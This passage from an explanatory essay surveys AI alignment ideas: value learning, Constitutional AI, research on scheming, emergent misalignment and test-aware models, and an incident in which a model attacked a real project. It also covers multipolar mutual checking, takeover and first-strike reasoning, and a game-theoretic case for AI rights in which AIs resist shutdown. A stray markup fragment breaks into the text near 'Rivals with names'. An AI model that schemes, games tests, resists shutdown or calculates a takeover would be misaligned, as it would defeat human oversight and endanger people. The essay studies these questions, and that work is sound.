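CEV also needs people's wishes to agree once they have thought things through. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a strong version, in which most powerful people, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and want to pursue it. If that were true, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future, though most people would want a lot of evidence before giving anyone that power. If people's wishes don't agree, an AI following CEV would do little beyond preventing a few things that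 almost everyone opposes.

### Could an AI learn values from examples?

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build more intelligent machines whose goal was human happiness, as measured by what the simple machines had learned.

Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human, so a tiny smiley face wouldn't fool it. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the AI could tell a tiny smiley face from a human smile and still count both as smiles, because its training examples had never included a microscopic smiley face and so didn't settle whether it was a smile.

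An AI could learn many different concepts from the same examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of examples fits an enormous number of these ways of sorting, and which one the AI learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he said might not be true, about an army's neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to recognise the weather, because the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the photos without them on sunny days. Even a perfect concept of a smile might not be enough, since the AI could fix everyone's face in a permanent smile.

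Hibbard returned to the subject in a 2012 exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. He pointed out that linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but computers that followed those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large amounts of real text did better. He expected learning to work better for values too, and thought that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to learn what humans value.

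As a forecast about learning, this has held up very well. Language models are trained on vast numbers of human arguments about right and wrong, including ones about borderline cases, rather than on a few hundred labelled photographs. A current model can easily explain why a galaxy of smiley faces isn't a happy one.

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He agreed that a superintelligence could learn human values, but saw no reason to expect it to act on them. He was also unsure what "human values" meant, such as whether the term includes the values of infants or of software copies of people, and how an AI should combine the values of people who disagree.

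Hibbard thought there was a range of adequate answers to such questions. He argued that almost everyone considers human extinction close to the worst possible outcome, so an AI with any reasonable summary of human values would avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that some people who care most about suffering wouldn't agree, and that an AI could avoid extinction by keeping people in zoos. Hibbard was more worried about an AI that accurately learned the values of a few rich and powerful people and then dominated everyone else for the benefit of those few. Better value specification would not prevent that, and might make it easier.

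### Could people leave the values unspecified?

Mark Miller and his co-authors would avoid most of this work. In Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, they point out that philosophers have always disagreed about values and that civilisation manages without agreement. People who want different things trade when both sides expect to gain, and nobody has to define a goal for society as a whole. Miller and his co-authors want to bring AIs into the same arrangement. They argue that an AI's drive to acquire resources is harmless if it can acquire them only through voluntary exchange, so "we need not worry about their goal structure". They add that the arrangement could fail if one participant became nearly as large as the rest of the world.

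People would still have to specify what makes an exchange voluntary. Suppose an AI befriends the lonely owner of a power station and talks him into selling it for almost nothing. The AI hasn't used force and may not have lied. Rules about fraud and manipulation have borderline cases, just as smiles do, although people have had centuries of practice with such rules.

Miller and his co-authors also acknowledge that written agreements aren't enough. A contract that covered every possible situation would cost far too much to draft, so people rely on culture to fill the gaps, and shame helps keep them from exploiting the gaps that remain. Foresight Institute expects it to be difficult to build AIs that feel something like shame when they do wrong. That seems to revive the case for built-in values, because an AI without anything like shame would have to be watched much more closely.

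In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's objective to an incomplete employment contract. A robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room has no reason to go around a vase in its path. A human worker on the same terms would avoid the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AIs that can work out these unwritten terms, instead of trying to write an objective with no gaps.

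Their approach has an advantage over fixing an AI's values in advance, since courts and customs can deal with new situations as they come up. But the worker avoids the vase partly because he doesn't want to break other people's things and partly because he might lose his job. A robot that understood the custom perfectly would still need one of these reasons to follow it.

### What developers do now

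AI companies combine written principles with learning from examples. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's early method. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. An AI then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

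The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is about 23,000 words long and devotes more space to reasons than to rules. For now, Anthropic asks Claude to give especially high priority to not undermining human oversight, in case training has given the model bad values that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, puts more weight on a chain of command, in which the company's rules come first, then instructions from the businesses that use its models, then instructions from users.

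These documents have gaps, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would expect. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote situations in which two reasonable principles conflict and gave them to twelve leading models. In more than 70,000 of these situations, the models behaved very differently from one another.

Training on written rules can still change behaviour a lot. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models to reason about rules against acting covertly. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models also became better at recognising tests, which probably explains part of the improvement.

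Training can also teach a model things its developers never intended. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and didn't know about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same.

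The model seems to have learned what sort of character would write such code for an unsuspecting user. Many of its values got worse together, which doesn't look much like Yudkowsky's examples, where an AI loses one value and keeps all the others. Values can also improve together. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's behaviour.

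Developers can't rely on spotting the bad examples beforehand, though. In Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

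In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. When researchers separately asked it about the attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

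The question was asked separately from the task, so the study doesn't prove that the model considered the harm while acting. Still, the model could recognise the act as harmful when asked, and do it anyway. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it's hard to know how they would behave outside one.

Better training may narrow this gap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to improve the behaviour of small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is encouraging for failures that developers know how to measure. But agents that improve ten scores are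 in much the same position as the AI that knew only about health and comfort, and they could worsen a failure that they don't measure without anyone noticing.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of Friendly AI was communicating the boundaries of a concept like "good". Language models have made that look much easier than he suggested. Muehlhauser's worry about motivation has held up better. An AI may be able to explain exactly why it shouldn't seize a power station and still seize it because that helps with its task. Many human thieves also know that stealing is wrong, so people who own valuable things don't rely only on other people's consciences.

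## How would many agents keep one another in check?

Suppose an AI that buys supplies for a steel company decides to break into a power station's control system and take electricity without paying. It has no objection to stealing, and no human works fast enough to catch it. Other AIs could still stop it, but only if four things go right.

One of the other agents has to notice the theft. To do that, it must be able to see what the steel company's AI does, or the traces a break-in leaves, and be skilled enough to recognise a theft that looks like ordinary traffic. It also has to work out which agent was responsible, since an accusation that names no one won't deter theft.

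The AI that notices the theft must then gain more by exposing it than by keeping quiet. Watching uses computing power and accusing a strong neighbour is risky, so every AI would rather leave the job to someone else. The AI that notices could also agree to keep quiet in exchange for a share of the electricity.

Someone must also have the power to stop or punish the thief, for example by cutting its network access or seizing its money. Usually no single AI will be strong enough, so each must be able to count on others to join in. An AI that stops trading with the thief while everyone else carries on loses a customer and achieves nothing. An AI has little to lose by acting if it expects the rest to act too, but none will act if they all expect the others to stand by. The same AIs with the same values could therefore either stop the thief or do nothing, depending on what they expect of one another.

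### Police clauses

The idea is older than the 2008 debate. In his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that institutions already control other institutions, which suggested to him that AI systems could control other AI systems. A Foresight Institute blog post gives most of the credit for the idea to *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes a world around 2050 in which fully automated companies do all the productive work and pay the taxes that support everyone else. "Police" clauses in their core laws would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing it services or even by force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make an overgrown company split into competitors.

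Moravec, though, treated policing as a backup. He wanted people first to write something like the entire body of corporate law, including human rights, into each company's basic motivations, so that it would have "no desire to cheat". The police would deal with the occasional rogue created by accident or human malice, and people could rely on the police because they too would have these laws built in. This early version of mutual checking therefore already assumed a lot of value alignment.

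Charles Platt, who interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots breaking the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, according to an extract in Elon University's predictions database. He thought everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the corporate laws that control them.

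### Rivals with names

text's absence of one, so none is used.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Brin wants to do without the built-in laws. He expects very capable AIs to argue their way around any ethical code, as powerful people always have. In *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities* (2026), he adds that an AI being taught ethics will find innumerable counterexamples in its training data. He relies instead on *reciprocal accountability*, in which rivals expose one another's faults, as opposing lawyers and competing scientists do. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024), he briefly explains the idea by calling lawyers "hypersmart organic predators" that people already set against each other.

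Most of Brin's proposal concerns how to tell who did what. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he complains that people picture AIs as the property of a few giant companies and governments, as blobs that copy themselves into every corner of the internet, or as one all-powerful Skynet. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He thinks none of them has the separate rivals that accountability needs, so he proposes AIs that are distinct individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength", each with a registered name.

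A name that consists only of code can be faked, so Brin would tie each AI's name to a "Soul Kernel", a record in one specific piece of hardware. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, and the kernel would serve as its proof of identity. A customer or a rival could query the kernel before doing business and turn away any AI that had none. Weaker AIs would need a registered AI to vouch for them. Brin likes this approach partly because a boycott can spread much faster than a parliament can pass a law.

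To encourage AIs to expose bad behavior, Brin would reward those that stop it with extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources. The watchers would then get smarter along with the agents they watch, and nobody would have to list every forbidden act in advance. But the rewards would also make the best watchers bigger, until no other agent was their equal. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) suggests letting AIs that grow and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones. He calls this part tricky and assumes that some AI will try to cheat, perhaps by flooding the world with offspring.

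A reader of that blog post liked the idea but feared an AI arms race, and said that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin agreed. He had declined to design courts for AIs in the *WIRED* essay, but a review of his book *AIlien Minds* that Brin (2026) posted on his blog lists "disputation arenas" as one of the book's three main ideas. These are formal contests for testing what AIs claim and do. In Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he calls for every agent to have a unique digital licence. These proposals require some trusted body to issue the licences and settle the disputes, so his system needs more central authority than the word "rivalry" suggests.

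### Small players and decent majorities

Brin would reward AIs for watching one another. In *Gaming the Future*, a book that Duettmann (2024) updated for LessWrong, Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann think ordinary self-interest would do much to keep AIs in check. An AI that is a small player gets most of what it wants by trading with others. It "has an interest in upholding the framework", as they write in their chapter for Foresight Institute, because helping to rob one partner would weaken the arrangement that lets it trade with the rest.

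Proponents of this approach take as their model the US Constitution, which gave officials only the power they needed for the job and set institutions with conflicting aims against one another. This makes government slower, which the proponents consider an advantage. The drafters were trying to avoid tyranny, which is easier than producing an ideal government. At the power station, one AI might schedule the electricity, another release the payments and a third operate the switches, so a thief would have to deceive or recruit all three.

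In January 2026, AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote about multipolar worlds, which he calls AI "polytheism". He points out that sociopaths and criminals don't take over human societies, and argues that others could likewise contain and shut down a rogue AI, provided that attack isn't much easier than defence and a large enough share of the AIs are aligned. OpenAI's Sam Altman has similarly argued that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones.

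So Millidge and Altman depend on most of the watchers having decent values, as Moravec did. Brin and *Gaming the Future* hope that selfish watchers will be enough. If most watchers do need decent values, mutual checking lowers the standard for alignment but doesn't remove it. Checking could still work if developers got some AIs wrong, but not if they made the same mistake in nearly all of them. Millidge thinks developers could learn from the failures and do better with the next AIs.

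Selfish AIs might at least combine against a bully. Millidge's evidence comes from strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a bigger empire grows faster, so one player's lead should grow until that player wins. This happens in games against the computer, but when several humans play, they see it coming and ally against the leader, who could beat any one of them but not all of them together. He concedes that this works better in games than it did in history, because players can talk instantly, as AIs could, and care only about winning.

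His games also tend to end with two evenly matched alliances permanently at war, which would not do much to reassure humans living between them. Millidge doesn't present any of this as settled. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026), he says of the many-AI scenario that "we kind of have no real clue what's going on".

### How much watching is enough?

Suppose the steel company's AI gains G if it gets away with the theft and loses L if the others catch and punish it, which happens with probability p. If it doesn't steal, it gains and loses nothing. The theft is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so the AI steals whenever p is below G/(G + L).

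Suppose G is 5 and L is 1. The others then need to catch the thief at least 83% of the time, so a single watcher that notices 10% of thefts won't deter it. But if there are twenty such watchers and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all miss is 0.9^20, or about 12%. They catch the thief about 88% of the time, and the AI leaves the power station alone. The most attractive feature of mutual checking is that many poor watchers can do the job of one excellent overseer, which nobody knows how to build.

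| Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Watchers | Chance they catch it | Chance needed | Does it steal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 independent | 88% | 83% | No |
| 5 | 1 | 20 that fail together | 10% | 83% | Yes |
| 99 | 1 | 20 independent | 88% | 99% | Yes |
| 99 | 1 | 44 independent | just over 99% | 99% | No |
| 99 | 15 | 20 independent | 88% | 87% | No |

Deterring a crime with a bigger gain takes more watchers or a bigger penalty. With G at 99, the others could go from 20 watchers to 44, or keep the 20 and raise L from 1 to 15. The *Gaming the Future* argument helps with the penalty, because the more an AI earns from honest trade, the more it loses if its partners drop it. A richer economy can therefore deter larger crimes with the same amount of watching.

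However, the other AIs may not punish every theft that is noticed. If the twenty watchers notice 88% of thefts but the other AIs act on only 90% of reports, the thief is punished 79% of the time. That is below the 83% needed to deter the AI with G at 5, so it goes back to stealing.

Another difficulty with rewarding informers is that some accusations will be false. Suppose twenty watchers monitor 1,000 AIs, ten of which are thieves, and each watcher has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing any given honest AI. Together they will accuse about nine thieves and about 180 honest AIs. Requiring two accusers cuts the number of honest suspects to about 17, but also cuts the chance of catching a thief to 61%, which is too low to deter theft. Brin's arenas would have to reliably separate the guilty from the innocent after the accusation, using evidence that humans may not be able to follow.

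### Watchers that fail together

Everything above depends on the watchers making different mistakes. If all twenty miss the same thefts, they catch the AI 10% of the time, no more often than one watcher would, and deter it only when the penalty is at least nine times the prize.

Engineers have long experience of this problem. John Downer begins his discussion of redundancy in aircraft with a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The plane had flown into volcanic ash, which affected all the engines at once, whereas four separate failures on one flight would have been nearly impossible. Downer argues that regulators' reliance on redundancy leads to imperfect predictions about how safe a system will be in practice.

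A trick that fools one copy of an AI model will probably fool the other copies. Different models may share blind spots too if their makers trained them on similar data. Suppose a flaw common to all the watchers hides 5% of possible thefts. Then no number of watchers can catch more than 95% of possible thefts, or deter an AI that gains 99 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught. The hidden thefts would make up far more than 5% of those that AIs actually attempt, because a clever thief looks for thefts that nobody can see.

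Brin's registered identities don't solve this, because two copies with separate names, each held responsible for what it does, will still overlook the same things. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives a better reason for optimism. It argues that an ecosystem would put more resources into rigorous red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) than a single organisation would, and so would be harder for an AI to deceive. That seems right as long as the ecosystem's members look for weaknesses in different ways.

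### First strikes

The penalty in the model also works only if someone is left to impose it. That's a reasonable assumption when an AI steals electricity, but an AI that seizes control of all its rivals has nobody left to fear, even if they all saw the attack coming. Detection then matters only if it comes early enough for the others to stop the attack, and the potential gain is as large as it can be. Deterrence is therefore least reliable against a takeover, the crime that worries Yudkowsky most.

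In a simple example, twenty equally strong AIs can each expect to keep 5% of the world's wealth if they stay at peace. An AI that attacks the rest will either win everything or lose everything. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the wealth, attacking raises an AI's expected wealth only when its chance of winning is above 6.25%. With no advantage from surprise, each AI's chance is about 5%, so they all do better to keep trading. But if striking first doubles the chance to 10%, an AI can expect to gain by attacking, and it also has to worry that the others have made the same calculation. An AI that had little use for the last nine-tenths of the world's wealth would be more cautious, but one that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would not, because it could use all of that wealth.

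*Gaming the Future* uses this danger to argue against building a singleton. In a world of several nuclear powers, it argues, any actor that expects a rival to take over soon has reason to destroy that rival first, even if people are wrong to think a takeover is possible. That is right, but having many AIs doesn't remove the danger by itself. If weaker AIs tend to gang up on a leader, as in Millidge's games, the leader has a reason to attack before they do.

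An attack's chance of success depends on the balance between attack and defence. Millidge thinks that defenders generally have the advantage in computer security and that AI security engineers could increase it, though he suspects a true superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. He finds biological weapons harder to judge, but says that the attacker would have to work in secret, while defenders could work openly with AIs almost as capable as the attacker, and that a cure might be easier to make than the weapon. *Gaming the Future* calls for security that holds however intelligent the attacker is and, for physical threats, an "active shield" of watchers who monitor one another.

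The comparison with criminals also depends on how much damage one crime can do. A city can live with a few successful burglaries a year but not a few engineered plagues, however well its police do on average. Even if each attack has a 99% chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attacks will succeed.

Defences that stop a misaligned AI from harming people also stop an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned rivals, a side effect that Millidge calls a paradox. Better defences therefore make a multipolar world more likely, and he isn't sure that such a world is safer than one with a singleton.

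### How far does the comparison with people go?

Supporters of mutual checking can point out that human institutions have already dealt with nonhuman agents. Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations are artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. Nobody has solved value alignment for corporations, yet people mostly manage to live with them.

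But corporations consist of people, who can leak documents, refuse orders and go to prison. Even a dictator needs soldiers and tax collectors, and loses power if enough of them stop obeying. An AI could fill all those posts with copies of itself. Millidge notes that poor communication and officials who pursue their own interests eventually limit the growth of large human organisations. AIs might share their internal states directly and have few such problems. If so, they would lack one of the limits that keep human powers roughly comparable.

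A million AI copies that act as one would be a single very large agent, although a registry might list them as a million small ones. Guy Huntington, an identity consultant whose work Brin discusses, has considered AIs whose copies serve a larger whole like workers in a hive, but giving each copy a number doesn't make it independent of the whole.

Most people also dislike theft and murder in themselves, so the police only have to deal with the exceptions. Michael Anissimov, replying to an earlier post by Brin, objected that such feelings evolved over millions of years of living in groups and wouldn't exist in AIs "without intense study and programming". The Foresight blog post accepted this but argued that it made little difference, because the advantages of belonging to civilisation are so great that AIs "will have no other rational choice". A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable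 values* similarly expects a sufficiently capable AI to work out when cooperation is a good strategy, even if it doesn't value cooperation.

That answer holds only while the AI still needs civilisation. Human norms are most useful when someone could cheat safely, because strategy then gives them no reason not to. But Anissimov was too pessimistic about language models, which pick up a good deal of human morality even if they don't reliably act on it. The agents watching one another in the near future therefore probably won't be purely selfish.

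AIs might be better than people at acting together, because humans can't read each other's minds and so can never be sure that an ally will turn up. *Gaming the Future* cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that AIs able to inspect one another's source code could cooperate where humans wouldn't. An AI that could prove it would join a boycott would remove the doubt that stops others from joining. But it could also use the same kind of proof to commit itself to a deal that excludes humans, as *Gaming the Future* warns.

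Checks and balances also protect some groups much better than others. Slavery remained legal for more than seventy years after the US Constitution divided power among institutions. *Gaming the Future* blames the atrocities that humans commit against animals on the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species. Companies watch one another closely for fraud and broken contracts, but a company doesn't lose its trading partners for slaughtering chickens. If the steel company's AI steals from a human, the other AIs will punish it only if they have some reason to treat that as a crime.

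## Would shared law protect humans whatever the AIs want?

Hanson thinks AIs will treat robbing a human as a crime if the law against it is the same law that stops them robbing one another. He made this argument in 2009, after hearing two groups describe the robots they wanted. Most of his law and economics students wanted robots to be stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. Two dozen experts at a workshop didn't mind how capable robots became, but mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought even the experts had overlooked shared law, which he considered more important.

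He compared choosing robots to someone who has to emigrate choosing a country. People would want to live near those they already liked, find buyers for their skills, get good things cheaply and be safe from robbers and murderers. Few would look for a country whose inhabitants were dim and sickly, or study how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about the job market, but just as much about prices and crime.

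While AIs are not vastly more capable than people, humans are like an emigrant who still has to work. They should want AIs that obey the law and are otherwise as capable as possible, because those make the best trading partners. Once AIs are far ahead, humans will have few skills to sell and will live like pensioners, on income from what they own. Hanson expects the AIs' economy to be so rich that this income would buy humans a comfortable but not central place in it.

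The tastes of trading partners matter much less to Hanson, since you can sell bread to people whose politics you hate. He admits that newcomers who love hiking will crowd your favourite trails, while newcomers who share your taste in food will bring more restaurants that serve it. But he thinks such effects are usually small compared with the benefits of peace and productive neighbours. An AI whose goal is to calculate pi would be like the hikers, because it would compete with people for electricity and push up the price. If there were no limit to how much electricity it would use, that effect might be large.

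Hanson still cares about some of what AIs want, because newcomers with votes might overturn the law that made the country attractive, and very unhappy ones might revolt. So the AIs must find the law good enough that they would rather settle disputes under it than fight.

### Why it has to be the same law

The law could forbid anyone from taking a power station without paying its owner, or it could only forbid AIs from taking one another's stations without paying. Both rules protect the AIs from one another equally well, but the second lets them take human-owned stations without paying. Hanson's argument is incomplete without some reason why AIs would keep the first rule.

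One reason AIs might uphold humans' property rights is that their finances will probably be intertwined. A company that owns a power station might have both human and AI shareholders and owe money to other AIs. If somebody cancelled the humans' shares, the lenders might wonder whether their own claims would be next. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it also has a selfish reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong take property from the weak.

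These reasons are weaker if the AIs can single out humans. Humans are easy to tell from AIs, so a rule that takes property only from humans needn't threaten an ageing AI. Hanson's comparison also leaves out that human pensioners are protected partly because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human.

### Is trade a poor substitute for good values?

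Katja Grace objects that people would gain far more from an AI that wanted their good than from one that traded with them. Everyone already benefits from trading with the world economy, but that benefit is small compared with having the whole economy devoted to pleasing you. An AI that wanted people's good would also look after things that nobody had thought to put in a contract.

Grace nevertheless agrees with Hanson that law deserves more of the effort, because rules are easier to check than values. If you can't predict what a cleverer agent with good values would do, you can't easily tell from an agent's behaviour whether it has them. She compares AIs with companies, which can already do more than any one person. It's hard to find out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but it would be almost impossible to find out whether its decisions about them were the best ones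 according to some agreed set of values.

People who didn't build an AI have the most to gain from rules, because they could check for themselves whether it had stolen anything, but would have to take its makers' word that its values were good.

Grace makes an exception for a first AI so powerful that nobody except its programmer has any say, because its values would then matter most, as Yudkowsky argues. She doesn't expect this to happen, so her preference for rules, like Hanson's, depends on there being no local takeoff.

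### What happened to outsiders before

Critics of Hanson point to European colonialism. European states fought one another for centuries, but they also signed treaties and divided much of the world between them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming the African coast, and no African ruler took part. An African or American ruler who relied for protection on the laws Europeans used among themselves would usually have met disaster.

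Hanson could answer that the colonisers broke his condition, because they didn't apply the same law to everyone. In 1823, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Native American nations could occupy their land but couldn't sell the title to private buyers. That answer saves the argument, but it also shows that the condition is hard to meet. The Europeans had courts, contracts and a strong attachment to property, yet they didn't extend equal rights to people who were too weak to insist on them.

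Humans would start in a better position than the colonised peoples did. They own nearly everything now, and AIs are entering an economy that already runs on human law. But being inside the legal system hasn't always protected people. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, whose assets it could seize. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because nobody could recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The Inquisition continued even though Portugal lost much of its commercial class. Salib and Goldstein use the story to warn about how humans might treat AIs with property, but in the human retirement Hanson describes, people would be the ones with wealth and little power.

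AIs could also take the power stations legally if they could first change the law. They might persuade a legislature to tax human-owned stations until the owners had to sell. The obvious precaution is to deny AIs the vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that immigrants and foreign companies often have secure property without full political rights, because a government that taxed away all their property would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

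But an AI doesn't need a vote to draft a bill, advise a judge or run a lobbying campaign. Brin warns that a law protects people only until somebody captures it, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans will lose political influence gradually without any AI planning it.

### A game between humans and AIs

Hanson asks why AIs would respect human property. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start with the fact that AIs own no property themselves. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The old AI has reason to resist, and if it does, the police and the government will take the company's side. Threatening it with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down or retrain it.

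They model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting an AI down, and an AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

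If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. So whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

A right not to be shut down seems like an obvious remedy. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, but would have to treat them better. If the AIs' payoff from obeying were, say, 1,500 and the humans' payoff were 3,500, the AIs would prefer obeying to fighting, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone.

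However, this bargain works only if there is more than 4,000 to share, because the AIs need more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would be possible. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it later.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract between humans and AIs not to fight would be worthless, because the winner of a fight could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine formula in exchange for some computing time. In their model, each bargain gives each side a payoff of 3, and the bargains can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained slightly more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

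| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

With these rights, trading is the AIs' best choice if they expect humans to trade, but attacking is still better if they expect humans to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both peace and war remain stable outcomes, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

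A long future of trade makes peace much more robust, because each side can tolerate more doubt about the other. Suppose the AIs think humans will trade with probability p, and that peaceful trade is worth T to each side in total. Trading is worth T to the AIs if humans also trade and nothing if humans attack, so its expected value is pT. Attacking is worth 5,000 if humans trade and 1,000 if they attack, so its expected value is 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). The AIs should therefore trade if p is above 1,000/(T − 4,000). With 1,667 bargains, they would have to be 99.9% sure that humans wouldn't attack. With 2,000 bargains they would need to be 50% sure, and with 5,000 only about 9% sure.

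Salib and Goldstein think humans could reduce this doubt by granting the rights early, to AIs too weak to demand them. Humans would give something up by doing so, which would make the gesture more believable than a promise.

Two simplifications in the model favor peace. First, it ignores *discounting*, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more bargains, but if the discount is large enough, no number of bargains is enough. If each bargain counted for 0.1% less than the one before, an infinite series would be worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 prize for attacking. Second, the model keeps that prize at 5,000 however rich trade makes the other side. In reality, an AI could trade for years, keep what it had earned and then attack a richer world.

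Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study in which Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with war. But in all these cases, each side had something to offer that the other couldn't simply make for itself.

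### When the rights stop working

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AIs, which might win or lose a war with humans. They write that if the first AIs to receive rights could already crush humanity with almost no loss to themselves, humans would die whether or not the AIs had rights.

They also illustrate the cost of war with an example of dividing resources. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting and should accept any peaceful share larger than that. Humans would fare much worse under the same calculation if AIs were stronger. If AIs had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1%, they could expect about 98%, and fear of war would give them no reason to leave humans more than about 2%. In a rich enough economy, 2% might still pay for the comfortable retirement Hanson describes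 for humans.

Contract and property rights could help a moderately powerful AI become that strong by letting it buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, AIs might have to keep records of how they use their computing power and get human approval before improving themselves. They wouldn't get a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely. As a last resort, humans could build a system to cripple production of advanced AI chips if AIs took over. Losing the chips would hurt AIs much more than people, so the threat might deter an attack even if it couldn't stop one.

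### Could people live on their wages?

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human work staying valuable. Otherwise, AIs would eventually have nothing to gain from trading with people, and their model would no longer predict peace. They think human work could keep its value even if AIs became better than humans at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. You have a comparative advantage in a task if you give up less than others do by performing it.

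Suppose an AI and a human can both write research reports and repair computers.

| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 20 | 5 reports |
| **Human** | 1 | 2 | Half a report |

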